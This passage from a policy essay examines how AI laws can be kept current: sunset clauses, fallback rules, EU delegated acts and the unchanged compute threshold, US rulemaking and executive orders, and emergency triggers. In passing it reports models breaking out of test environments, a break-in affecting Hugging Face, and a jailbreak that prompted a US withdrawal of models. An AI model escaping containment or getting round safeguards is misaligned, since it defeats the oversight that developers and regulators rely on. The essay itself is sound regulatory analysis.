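A three-year term is much safer than a ten-year one. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about 35-fold in three years and about 145,000-fold in ten, and the ten-year figure is far too uncertain to plan around.

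But a temporary ban can become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. This is the closest precedent for the 2026 draft, and it supports critics' fear that the draft's three-year ban would be extended too. The comparison isn't exact, since state AI laws have many more defenders than taxes on internet access do. Congress has also refused twice to override those laws, first in the budget bill and later the same year in the defence bill. A drafter who wants the three-year limit to hold could still forbid extensions unless Congress has received a public report on how the federal duties are working.

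### Who gains from deadlock

Legislators often disagree, run out of time or get distracted by an appointment, so a drafter should expect that nobody will act by the expiry date at least once. What happens then depends on which part of the law expires:

| What expires | If the legislature does nothing | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to test models | Developers no longer have to test | Developers that opposed the duty |
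| An exemption from that duty | The duty covers the exempted developers too | Supporters of the duty |
| A federal ban on state AI laws | States can enforce their laws again | States that want to regulate |
| An emergency power to block a model | The agency can no longer block releases | Developers, and critics of wide state powers |

If a safety duty has an expiry date, a small group can end it by stalling its renewal, without having to defend that result in a vote. Putting an expiry date on an exemption makes the developers who benefit from it justify renewing it, and they have the money and technical evidence to do that. The public has no comparable lobby to argue for renewing a testing duty.

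Expiry dates therefore suit the parts of an AI law that reduce protection, such as the EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on sale. They also suit exemptions for small developers, which make sense while only large companies can train dangerous models. That could change within a few years as training becomes cheaper.

Duties to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and keep records should have no end date, because the need for them doesn't depend on how capable models are. The basic duty to test for serious dangers shouldn't expire either. The case for making strong emergency powers permanent is less clear, because an agency can abuse them and the public has an interest in making the government ask for them again. As with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, drafters have to weigh the risk that a power lapses while it is still needed against the risk that it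 stays in force after it isn't.

If duties are permanent and exemptions temporary, the law will tend to grow stricter whenever legislators cannot agree, even if AI turns out to be less dangerous than they feared. Drafters can reduce this bias towards regulation by writing the permanent duties in general terms and letting the specific requirements expire. The list of tests that developers must run, for example, will probably be out of date in two years whether or not AI is dangerous.

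### Fallback rules

If a list of tests expires without a replacement, developers might reasonably conclude that they no longer have to test anything. A fallback rule prevents this by stating what applies until the legislature or agency adopts something new. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) gives another reason to choose the fallback carefully. Its model of the renewal process implies that a temporary policy's survival depends less on the policy itself than on how acceptable key legislators find the permanent law that would apply if it lapsed.

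American farm policy has relied on an unattractive fallback for decades. Congress sets farm subsidies in temporary laws, which suspend permanent ones from 1938 and 1949. If a temporary law expires without a replacement, the old rules return, and the government has to support milk prices at a level far above the market. Almost nobody wants that, so Congress has kept passing extensions. These have often come late and lasted only a year, which shows that an unattractive fallback can force a decision but doesn't ensure that it is a good one.

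An AI law could use a milder version. Once the list of tests expired, each developer would have to choose its own tests, show that they matched the state of the art and publish its reasons. Most companies would prefer a clear list, because they would know when they had done enough, so they would have a reason to help the agency finish a new one. The public would still have some protection in the meantime. This would be hard to enforce, however, because a careless developer could choose easy tests and argue for months about what "state of the art" means.

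Alternatively, the old list could stay in force for a fixed extra period, such as six months. This is simpler for companies and gives a late agency time to finish. It works if the old tests are still useful, but a test that every new model passes easily would give false reassurance throughout the extension. The agency should therefore get only one extension, and only if it has already published a draft replacement.

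Anything issued under the expiring rule also needs a transition clause. If an agency has ordered a developer to fix a dangerous model, the order should outlast the list of tests that revealed the problem. Section 702 has a thorough transition clause, which keeps the court's orders, its power to enforce them and the companies' legal protection in force. If it kept only the orders, companies might refuse to comply for fear of being sued.

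A comfortable fallback removes some of the pressure to act. Members of Congress knew in June that surveillance would go on for another nine months, and almost six months later they still hadn't agreed on a renewal. The clause prevented a sudden gap, but it probably also made the lapse easier to accept. The fallback for a list of tests should be good enough to rely on for a few months, but inconvenient enough that both developers and the agency want to replace it.

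## Delegated rulemaking: letting an agency update the details

A list of safety tests that expires every two years is useful only if somebody writes the next one in time. Legislatures struggle to do this, so most delegate it to a ministry, a regulator or, in the EU, the Commission. Delegation can shorten the lag a great deal, but only if that body uses its power. The European Commission has been able to change the AI Act's compute threshold since August 2024 and has not done so.

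### What to delegate

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when a law's content is decided. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because legislators decide in advance how fast is too fast. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard because a court decides that afterwards, in each case. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder to use because drivers have to guess what a court would decide.

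The cheaper choice therefore depends largely on how often people will apply the law. In a simplified version of Kaplow's argument, writing a rule costs F and saves s each time somebody applies it. The rule pays for itself if

n × s > F

where n is the number of times people apply it before it goes out of date. Suppose a detailed list of tests costs €2 million to develop and saves €100,000 per model in legal advice and argument. It has to cover 20 models to be worth writing. If developers release 30 covered models a year, the list pays for itself in eight months. If they release five, it would have to stay useful for four years, and hardly any test of frontier models does.

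On cost alone, then, a general standard looks better where a few companies release a few models and tests go out of date quickly. But a developer that has to guess what "adequate testing" means may guess in its own favour, and the regulator may find out only after something has gone badly wrong. Drafters can combine a general standard with detailed rules. The statute can set the standard, such as a duty to test for serious dangers with state-of-the-art methods, and an agency can publish rules that spell out what currently satisfies it. The standard still applies if the agency is slow to update its rules.

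Aims, duties, maximum penalties and rights of appeal belong in the statute, because elected legislators should answer for those choices. The agency can set test methods, reporting formats and most numbers. A compute threshold is harder to assign because it is a technical detail that also decides which companies the law covers, and critics can fairly object that officials should not make that choice alone. A legislature can address much of this objection by stating the threshold's purpose in the statute, limiting how far the agency can move it, and keeping a veto.

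### How the EU delegates

Under the EU's treaties, legislators can let the Commission amend or supplement the "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts. They must define the aim, content, scope and duration of this power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold, the technical documents that developers must keep and the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use only within the eight areas that the Act already names, such as education or law enforcement. Only legislators can change the list of banned practices, so the ban on intimate images needed a full amendment.

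Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council receive the drafts at the same time as those experts, and the Commission normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. *Article 97*, in the European Commission's official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, gives Parliament and the Council three months to object after the Commission notifies them. Either can extend this by another three months or stop the act by objecting, but they cannot rewrite it. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

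A delegated act that took six months to prepare would therefore usually take effect after nine to twelve months. That is much faster than the AI Act's passage, but no faster than the July 2026 amendment, which took about eight months because a deadline was close. However, the Commission can act without an emergency, and disputes over machinery or medical devices cannot delay a new threshold.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, for any reason. Revocation does not affect acts already in force, so companies do not suddenly lose the rules they follow. This control is stronger than it may appear, because the Commission knows it could lose the power altogether if an act is badly received.

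The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the end, around the start of November 2028, and Parliament or the Council can oppose an extension until about the start of May 2029. If neither does, the power renews automatically for another five years. Making renewal the default, rather than expiry, suits a power to update rules, because if the power lapsed through inattention, the duties on developers would continue but the threshold would stay at its last value.

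However, the Commission's evaluation of the whole Act is due in August 2029, three months after the deadline for opposing renewal. Legislators will have to decide whether the Commission should keep its powers before they see the fullest account of how it has used them. Drafters can avoid this by setting the evaluation's due date before that deadline.

### The threshold that has not moved

The European Commission's *Article 51* treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as having "high impact capabilities" unless their developers show otherwise. It says the Commission "shall" amend this threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission therefore has a duty to make necessary changes, but it decides when a change is necessary.

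The European Commission could add further thresholds as well as change the existing one, according to its answers to common questions, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators that identify the most capable models. These powers matter because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, neither the EU's threshold nor the one the United States used until 2025 counted the computation a model uses after training.

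By the summer of 2025, France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, favoured revising it and letting developers rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of the AI Board, where national officials coordinate the Act. According to the Commission's list of meetings, the board did not meet in September and next met on 24 October.

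In the meantime, the Commission's research centre published a study by outside experts. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed adjusting the threshold through regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. The study carries the standard disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

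In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The July amendment to the Act did not change it, and the old threshold still applied when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. The official text still gave 10²⁵ in late November. The AI Board heard an update on the technology on 18 November, but Uuk's (2026) account of the meeting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* mentions no plan to revise the threshold. Even if the Commission adopted a delegated act today, the normal objection period would run until March 2027.

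The Commission has not explained the delay in any detail. One likely reason is that releasing dozens of models from safety duties would look bad politically after a year in which models under test broke into other companies' systems, even if none of the released models was close to the most advanced. Another is legal certainty, since developers plan training runs months ahead and frequent changes to the threshold would make planning harder. Both reasons have some merit, but the Commission could address them by publishing a decision to keep the current threshold, with its evidence, though the Act does not require it to do so.

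Leaving the threshold unchanged has done less harm than it might have, because the Act lets the European Commission make exceptions for individual models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not match the most advanced models. Under the Commission's guidance, the duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold and stop only if the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the duties, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of 60 independent experts.

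In Kaplow's terms, these corrections turn a rule back into a standard, because someone has to study each model. The Commission's safety unit has about 40 people, which may be enough for a handful of disputes a year. If more than a hundred models exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, studying them individually will become a poor use of the unit's time.

Reviewing the threshold regularly matters more than choosing the next number, because raising it to 10²⁶ would help only for a while. If the Commission had raised it in October 2025, the largest training runs would exceed the new threshold around March 2027 by the same factor as they exceeded the old one when the study came out that October, assuming the growth rate Epoch AI estimates.

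The purpose written into the Act also has a weakness that no update can fix. The Commission describes systemic risk as risk from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact, and accepts that the models covered will change as society adapts. So a model that could take over a small company network might count as a systemic risk in 2026 but not in 2028, when other models are far ahead of it, even though it would be just as able to attack the same network. The Commission's approach makes sense if defences keep pace, but a drafter who doubts they will should tie the threshold to a dangerous ability instead of to the state of the art.

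Some critics would prefer not to use such numbers at all. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls the compute thresholds a significant shift away from the technology-neutral approach of the original proposal. CERRE is right that a single number captures only one aspect of a model. But the neutral alternative, judging each model's capabilities, would require staff the Commission lacks.

### Guidelines and a code of practice

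Below its delegated acts, the Commission has two layers of softer rules that it can change more easily. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. Under the guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act does not contain this threshold, and neither Parliament nor the Council had a chance to veto it. The threshold is only a guide, since models on either side of it may be exceptions, and the EU's courts could reject it.

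Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it cannot know or estimate that figure, and the original model counts as a systemic risk, the test is a third of the Act's threshold, currently about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the guidelines define this number as a fraction of the threshold, it will change automatically if the Commission amends the threshold. Drafters can use the same technique wherever several numbers depend on one assumption, so that an agency cannot update one and forget the rest.

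The Code of Practice is more detailed and describes how developers can meet their duties on documentation, copyright and safety. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it in a little over nine months, with comments from almost a thousand participants, including companies, researchers and governments. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the code was not published until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

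The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and help with reviews of the Code "as appropriate", but sets no interval. A full rewrite by the same method would probably take most of a year. The drafters reduced the need for one by making developers do part of the updating. Signatories write their own safety frameworks, which describe the tests they run and the results that would lead them to hold a model back. They must reassess these frameworks at least every 12 months, and normally update the safety reports on their most capable models every six. The Code can therefore stay current for longer than a list of named tests could, but each company has considerable control over what counts as current.

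Officials and companies also add detail to the Code without changing its text. A taskforce of signatories met for the fourth time in July 2026 and, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, discussed how developers could use information about real-world use to assess risks after release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company must oversee, own, monitor and check its risks, and adds a detailed checklist. Developers now have to read such papers, as well as the Act, the guidelines and the Code, to know what the Commission expects.

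Regulatory capture is a serious danger here, because the companies that must follow the Code help interpret it in meetings closed to the public. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* adds that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with developers and expects these to continue alongside its new enforcement powers. Regulators need such talks, since developers know most about their own models, but the AI Office should publish its conclusions and let independent experts take part. It could also check what the companies tell it. In November, three non-profit groups complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

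The Code has less legal force than it could have had. The Act originally let the Commission formally approve a code and make it valid across the EU, but the July 2026 amendment removed that power. The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that codes have limited legal effect. A company that follows a code is not presumed to comply with the Act, as it would be if it followed an official technical standard. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The deadlines for the high-risk standards were missed, so the Code will probably remain the main source of detail for years.

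### Four years for an American rule

American agencies have broad powers to make rules but use them slowly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, respond to the important points and explain its final decision. For a significant rule, it also has to estimate costs and benefits and send drafts to the White House for review. Anyone harmed by the rule can sue, so agencies spend months preparing for a possible court case.

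In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to almost 14. The average is only a rough guide because the sample was small and not chosen to represent all rules. Still, a four-year lag equals the average age of the evidence in the five-year plan considered earlier. If an agency took four years to make a rule and started updating it as soon as it finished, the evidence behind the rule in force would be six years old on average.

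An agency can make an outside technical standard binding, but only in a particular edition, so it still has to amend its rule when the standards body publishes a new one. It may skip the comment period for "good cause", for instance if waiting would be dangerous, but courts read this exception narrowly.

Recent Supreme Court decisions have made old statutes less useful for new problems. For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended this practice and told judges to interpret statutes themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must also show that Congress clearly granted it. An agency that tried to regulate frontier models under a general law on consumer safety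 or defence production would probably lose on one of these grounds.

Drafters can avoid much of this problem by stating the agency's powers explicitly. In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for example to fill in details or to decide what is "appropriate", and said that judges should then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. An AI law should therefore state that the agency may raise or lower the compute threshold, replace it with another measure, and add or remove tests. A phrase such as "take measures necessary for AI safety" would invite a lawsuit over each of these changes.

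Some judges would go further and limit how much power Congress can delegate to agencies. But in 2025 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission, because the statute gave the agency enough guidance. So the statement of purpose that guides an agency on whether to raise or lower a threshold also helps protect that threshold in court.

Congress can cancel a new agency rule by a simple majority in both chambers, with the president's signature, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. A vote against one year's list of tests could therefore block the next year's. An AI statute could require the agency to issue a revised list after such a vote.

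### Fast measures that did not last

An American president can avoid most of these delays by issuing an executive order, but the next president can undo it in the same way. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order required the Commerce Department to update these figures regularly, which was a sensible way to keep them current. Biden issued the order under a 1950 law on defence production, without the involvement of Congress.

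In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Biden had signed the order less than 15 months earlier. Ansari argues that the order at least showed that governments can run a reporting system based on compute. That seems fair, although nobody could check whether the reported figures were accurate.

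The second measure, the "diffusion" rule on exports of advanced AI chips, lasted even less time. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Closed models weaker than the best openly published model were exempt, so the threshold for control would have risen automatically as open models improved.

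Companies had spent four months preparing for the rule, and most were due to comply from 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the requirements never applied. Export controls are exempt from the usual duty to invite comments before acting, so the government could act quickly both when the old administration issued the rule and when the new one dropped it.

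By contrast, the first Trump administration needed until 2020 to replace the car-emissions standards. Slow procedures protect a rule from the next government as well as from hasty officials. To allow fast updates without making the whole rule easy to undo, a drafter can put the duty to test and report in a statute, which only the legislature can repeal, and leave only the threshold to a fast procedure. The statute should also let an agency withdraw a threshold only by replacing it. A hostile administration could still set a very high threshold, but it would have to defend that choice against the law's stated purpose.

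### New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The main difference for keeping the law current is that New York created an office with rulemaking power in its Department of Financial Services, while California's technology department can only recommend changes.

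The department issued cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers in 2017, well before most American regulators, and it knows how to supervise companies much richer than itself. But it did not substantially revise those rules until November 2023, more than six years later, so giving an agency the power to make rules does not ensure that it will update them quickly.

South Korea has delegated more. Its AI Framework Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify and reduce risks from systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but leaves the amount to a presidential decree. The government published a draft decree on 12 November 2025 and took comments for 40 days. The final version set the amount at 10²⁶ FLOP and took effect with the Act, ten weeks after the draft appeared. The cabinet can change the amount in the same way, without a vote in parliament.

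This is probably the fastest procedure in any democracy with a compute threshold, but it also shows the drawback of leaving so much to the executive. The decree adds further conditions on how advanced and how risky a system must be, and officials reportedly said when the law took effect that no model in Korea or abroad yet met all of them. Parliament had passed a safety duty, and the government decided that it would apply to nobody for the time being. That may have been a reasonable way to give companies time, but it would have been harder to do quietly if the statute had specified which kinds of model the duty was meant to cover.

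### Two procedures that run to a schedule

None of these powers sets a deadline for the authority to act, but two older procedures do, and both have worked for decades.

In 1998 Congress made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress feared the ban would block legitimate uses it could not foresee, so it told the Librarian of Congress to decide on exemptions every three years. The Copyright Office collects evidence and makes recommendations. Since 2000 the Librarian has completed nine rounds, adding exemptions for uses such as repairing tractors and looking for security flaws. The 2009 round finished about nine months late, and the Librarian extended the old exemptions in the meantime.

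Each exemption ends after three years unless the Librarian renews it. Supporters once had to prove their whole case again in every round, even if nobody objected. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones for use on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition, and Congress restored the exemption by statute in 2014. Since the 2018 round, the Copyright Office has used a short procedure for unopposed renewals, which leaves more time for new requests.

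The procedure lets the Librarian make exceptions to only one ban. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI systems for bias and other faults. The Librarian refused, on the Copyright Office's advice that the main obstacles were the companies' own terms and account restrictions, which an exemption could not remove. An agency with a narrow power can keep a list of exemptions current for 25 years and still be unable to address a problem that falls outside that power.

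The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a simpler procedure for tightening limits on listed chemicals than for adding new ones. Countries must amend the treaty to control a new chemical, and the amendment binds only those that ratify it. To cut a listed chemical faster, they can "adjust" the timetable at one of their yearly meetings. An adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, without ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. Expert panels must review the science, technology and economics at least every four years so that the meetings have fresh evidence.

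The original treaty would have halved the use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying gases, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. By contrast, the 2016 amendment that added a new family of chemicals took more than two years to enter into force, and it applied only to the countries that had ratified it.

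Governments agreed to be bound by a majority vote partly because they expected never to need one, and in practice they have agreed adjustments by consensus. It also helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and were finding substitutes they could sell, and that a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Frontier AI also has few producers, but none of them is looking for a substitute for it.

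Here is how the procedures compare:

| | Who decides | How long it takes | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, subject to a veto | 3 to 6 months after adoption | The old number stays |
| US agency rule | The agency, subject to court review | About 4 years in the 2009 sample | The old rule stays |
| US executive order | The president | Immediate | The order stays |
| South Korean decree | The cabinet | 10 weeks from draft to effect | The old number stays |
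| US copyright exemptions | Librarian of Congress | Every 3 years | The exemption ends |
| Montreal adjustment | The parties, by two-thirds if necessary | 6 months after notice | The old timetable continues |

The copyright procedure is the only one in which doing nothing changes the law, and it has a fixed date for each decision. The equivalent for compute would be a threshold that expires, which would be dangerous if no other threshold replaced it. A milder default would raise the threshold each year in line with the largest training run developers have reported. This would suit the EU, which aims to cover the most advanced models. But it would be a mistake in a law aimed at a particular dangerous ability, because it would exempt models just as that ability became cheaper to obtain.

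Requiring a decision by a set date is safer and takes only a few words of legislation. The EU's legislators did this in July 2026, when they ordered the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlapping product rules by 2 August 2027. If they replaced "when necessary" in Article 51 with a yearly date, the Commission could still keep the threshold at 10²⁵, but it would have to adopt a decision and give its reasons.

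## Acting between scheduled dates: triggers, alerts and emergency powers

A yearly decision on the compute threshold would be a clear improvement, but a model can gain a dangerous ability the week after the decision. The response then has to wait almost a year for the next scheduled decision, and the lag adds to that delay.

Reviewing a rule more often helps only up to a point. An agency that reopened its rule every month would spend most of its time confirming that nothing important had changed, and developers would not know which version to prepare for. A law therefore also needs triggers, which are events or measurements that require or allow an authority to act before the next scheduled review.

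### How to build a trigger

The drafter has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what level counts, what must happen next and how soon.

How early a trigger works depends on what it measures. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training a model, but learns what the model can do only by testing it, and an incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong. Compute is the earliest measure but also the least informative, so a law can sensibly use all three. Crossing a compute threshold would require a notification, while a bad test result or serious incident would lead to a stronger response.

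Developers can measure fastest because they have the model before anyone else, but they lose money if the trigger goes off. An outside body has less reason to overlook a bad result, though it needs staff and access to the model. The law can require developers to report and also let outsiders raise an alarm.

The trigger level can be a number or a judgement. A legislature could require action whenever a model takes over a named test network in 3 of 10 attempts with a specified setup. Developers would know in advance what would trigger action, but the rule would miss a model that was dangerous in some other way. A phrase such as "serious danger to public safety" covers more, but people would argue over its meaning when time is short.

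The response should depend on how much a mistake would cost. In simplified form, a step is worth taking if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is right, B is the harm the step would then prevent and C is its cost. Suppose an information request costs €100,000 and would prevent €20 million of harm by exposing a real danger early. It is worth sending if the probability is above 0.5%. A withdrawal that costs the developer and its customers €800 million, and would prevent €2 billion of harm, needs a probability above 40%.

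Even a good test may not reach 40%, because dangerous models are rare. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, 2 of them dangerous, and its test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. On average it flags 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones, so almost three in four alarms are false. If the regulator ran a second, independent and equally accurate test on the flagged models, about 87% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but it would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%.

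With these numbers, one bad result justifies demanding information, but a withdrawal should wait for confirmation. If the possible harm were €20 billion, a withdrawal would be worthwhile at a 4% probability, and one bad result would be enough to justify it. Disagreements about triggers are often about how bad the worst case could be, which no test can settle.

### Alerts and designations under the AI Act

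The AI Act has one nearly complete trigger. *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will.

For models below the threshold, the Act relies partly on its scientific panel. Under *Article 90* (European Commission's official copy), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the stricter duties. The alert must give the facts and reasons and name a contact at the developer. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026). A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, although the AI Office may refuse the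 request.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which makes sense for a step that only starts an inquiry. The next step is designation, which brings the model's developer under the stricter duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a law firm's copy of the legislators' reasons, explains that the power to designate is for models the Commission did not know about or whose developers failed to notify it.

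The criteria for designation include a model's size, its training data and its number of users. The European Commission adds in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This partly fills a gap in the compute threshold, which does not count tools added after training. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The procedure is weak after an alert is issued, because the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter but has no deadline and no duty to answer the panel. Even if most of the panel thought that a model could shut down hospital networks in several countries, the Commission could lawfully leave the alert unanswered. Drafters could require the Commission to decide within two weeks and to publish its reasons if it chose not to act.

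The panel also started late. In July 2025, the Commission was planning to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025). But it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel could not send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

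Claude Mythos Preview came out during that gap. The Commission wanted access to it but had no power to require it. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had three powers over developers of general-purpose models, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as escalating steps. It can demand documents and information (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). As a last step, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall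 the model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request is enough for a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawing a model doesn't repeat that condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could withdraw a model faster than it could require better safeguards. A developer would argue in court that the harsher step needs at least as much evidence. Until a court decides, it will be unclear how quickly the Commission could remove a dangerous model from the market.

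So far the Commission seems to have used only its power to request information. It reported on 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, including whether the incident had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, designation, evaluation or withdrawal.

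The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission. This was at least ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, a delay that is reasonable for an inquiry into what went wrong but far too long if a model is still causing damage.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool. These talks save everybody time in ordinary supervision, but a developer could use them to delay during an emergency. The Act allows the Commission to make a developer's promises binding if the developer offers them in a formal dialogue, a method that Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition cases. A fixed end date for such a dialogue would make it more useful in a crisis.

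The European Commission has also added ways to learn of problems. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for people who work with developers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. Both groups may notice a danger long before a panel that meets a few times a year.

### How Washington withdrew a model in June

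The United States had no equivalent statute when it faced the same problem. In early June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. The order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) credits the order with creating a basis for workable regulation but criticises it for not making the framework mandatory.

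Within days, the government turned to a much stronger tool, export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a company that serves the public can't easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days later.

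Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". The government was apparently responding to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Because the government was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on a safety concern or punishing a company it disliked.

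OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

In October, Conner argued in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice. The order creates no licence, but a developer that has watched the government remove one competitor's models and limit another's release has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review. The Center for American Progress makes the same case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

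The government says developers choose whether to take part, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have used this order to create such a system, because the order cites no statute that would allow one, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. The government has the stronger argument about the order's text, but Conner describes the pressure on American developers more accurately. A licence normally comes with published conditions and a right of appeal, so developers may have ended up with the burden of licensing and few of its protections.

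The pressure also works only on companies the US government can reach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Once anyone can download a model, ordering its withdrawal achieves little, so a trigger for open models has to work before release.

The government acted quickly in June and reversed the action within three weeks, and both count in its favour. If the jailbreak did expose dangerous abilities, a four-year rulemaking would have come too late. But the government published no measure, threshold or procedure, so the next developer could not learn from the episode what to fix before release.

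### Fresh evidence between reports

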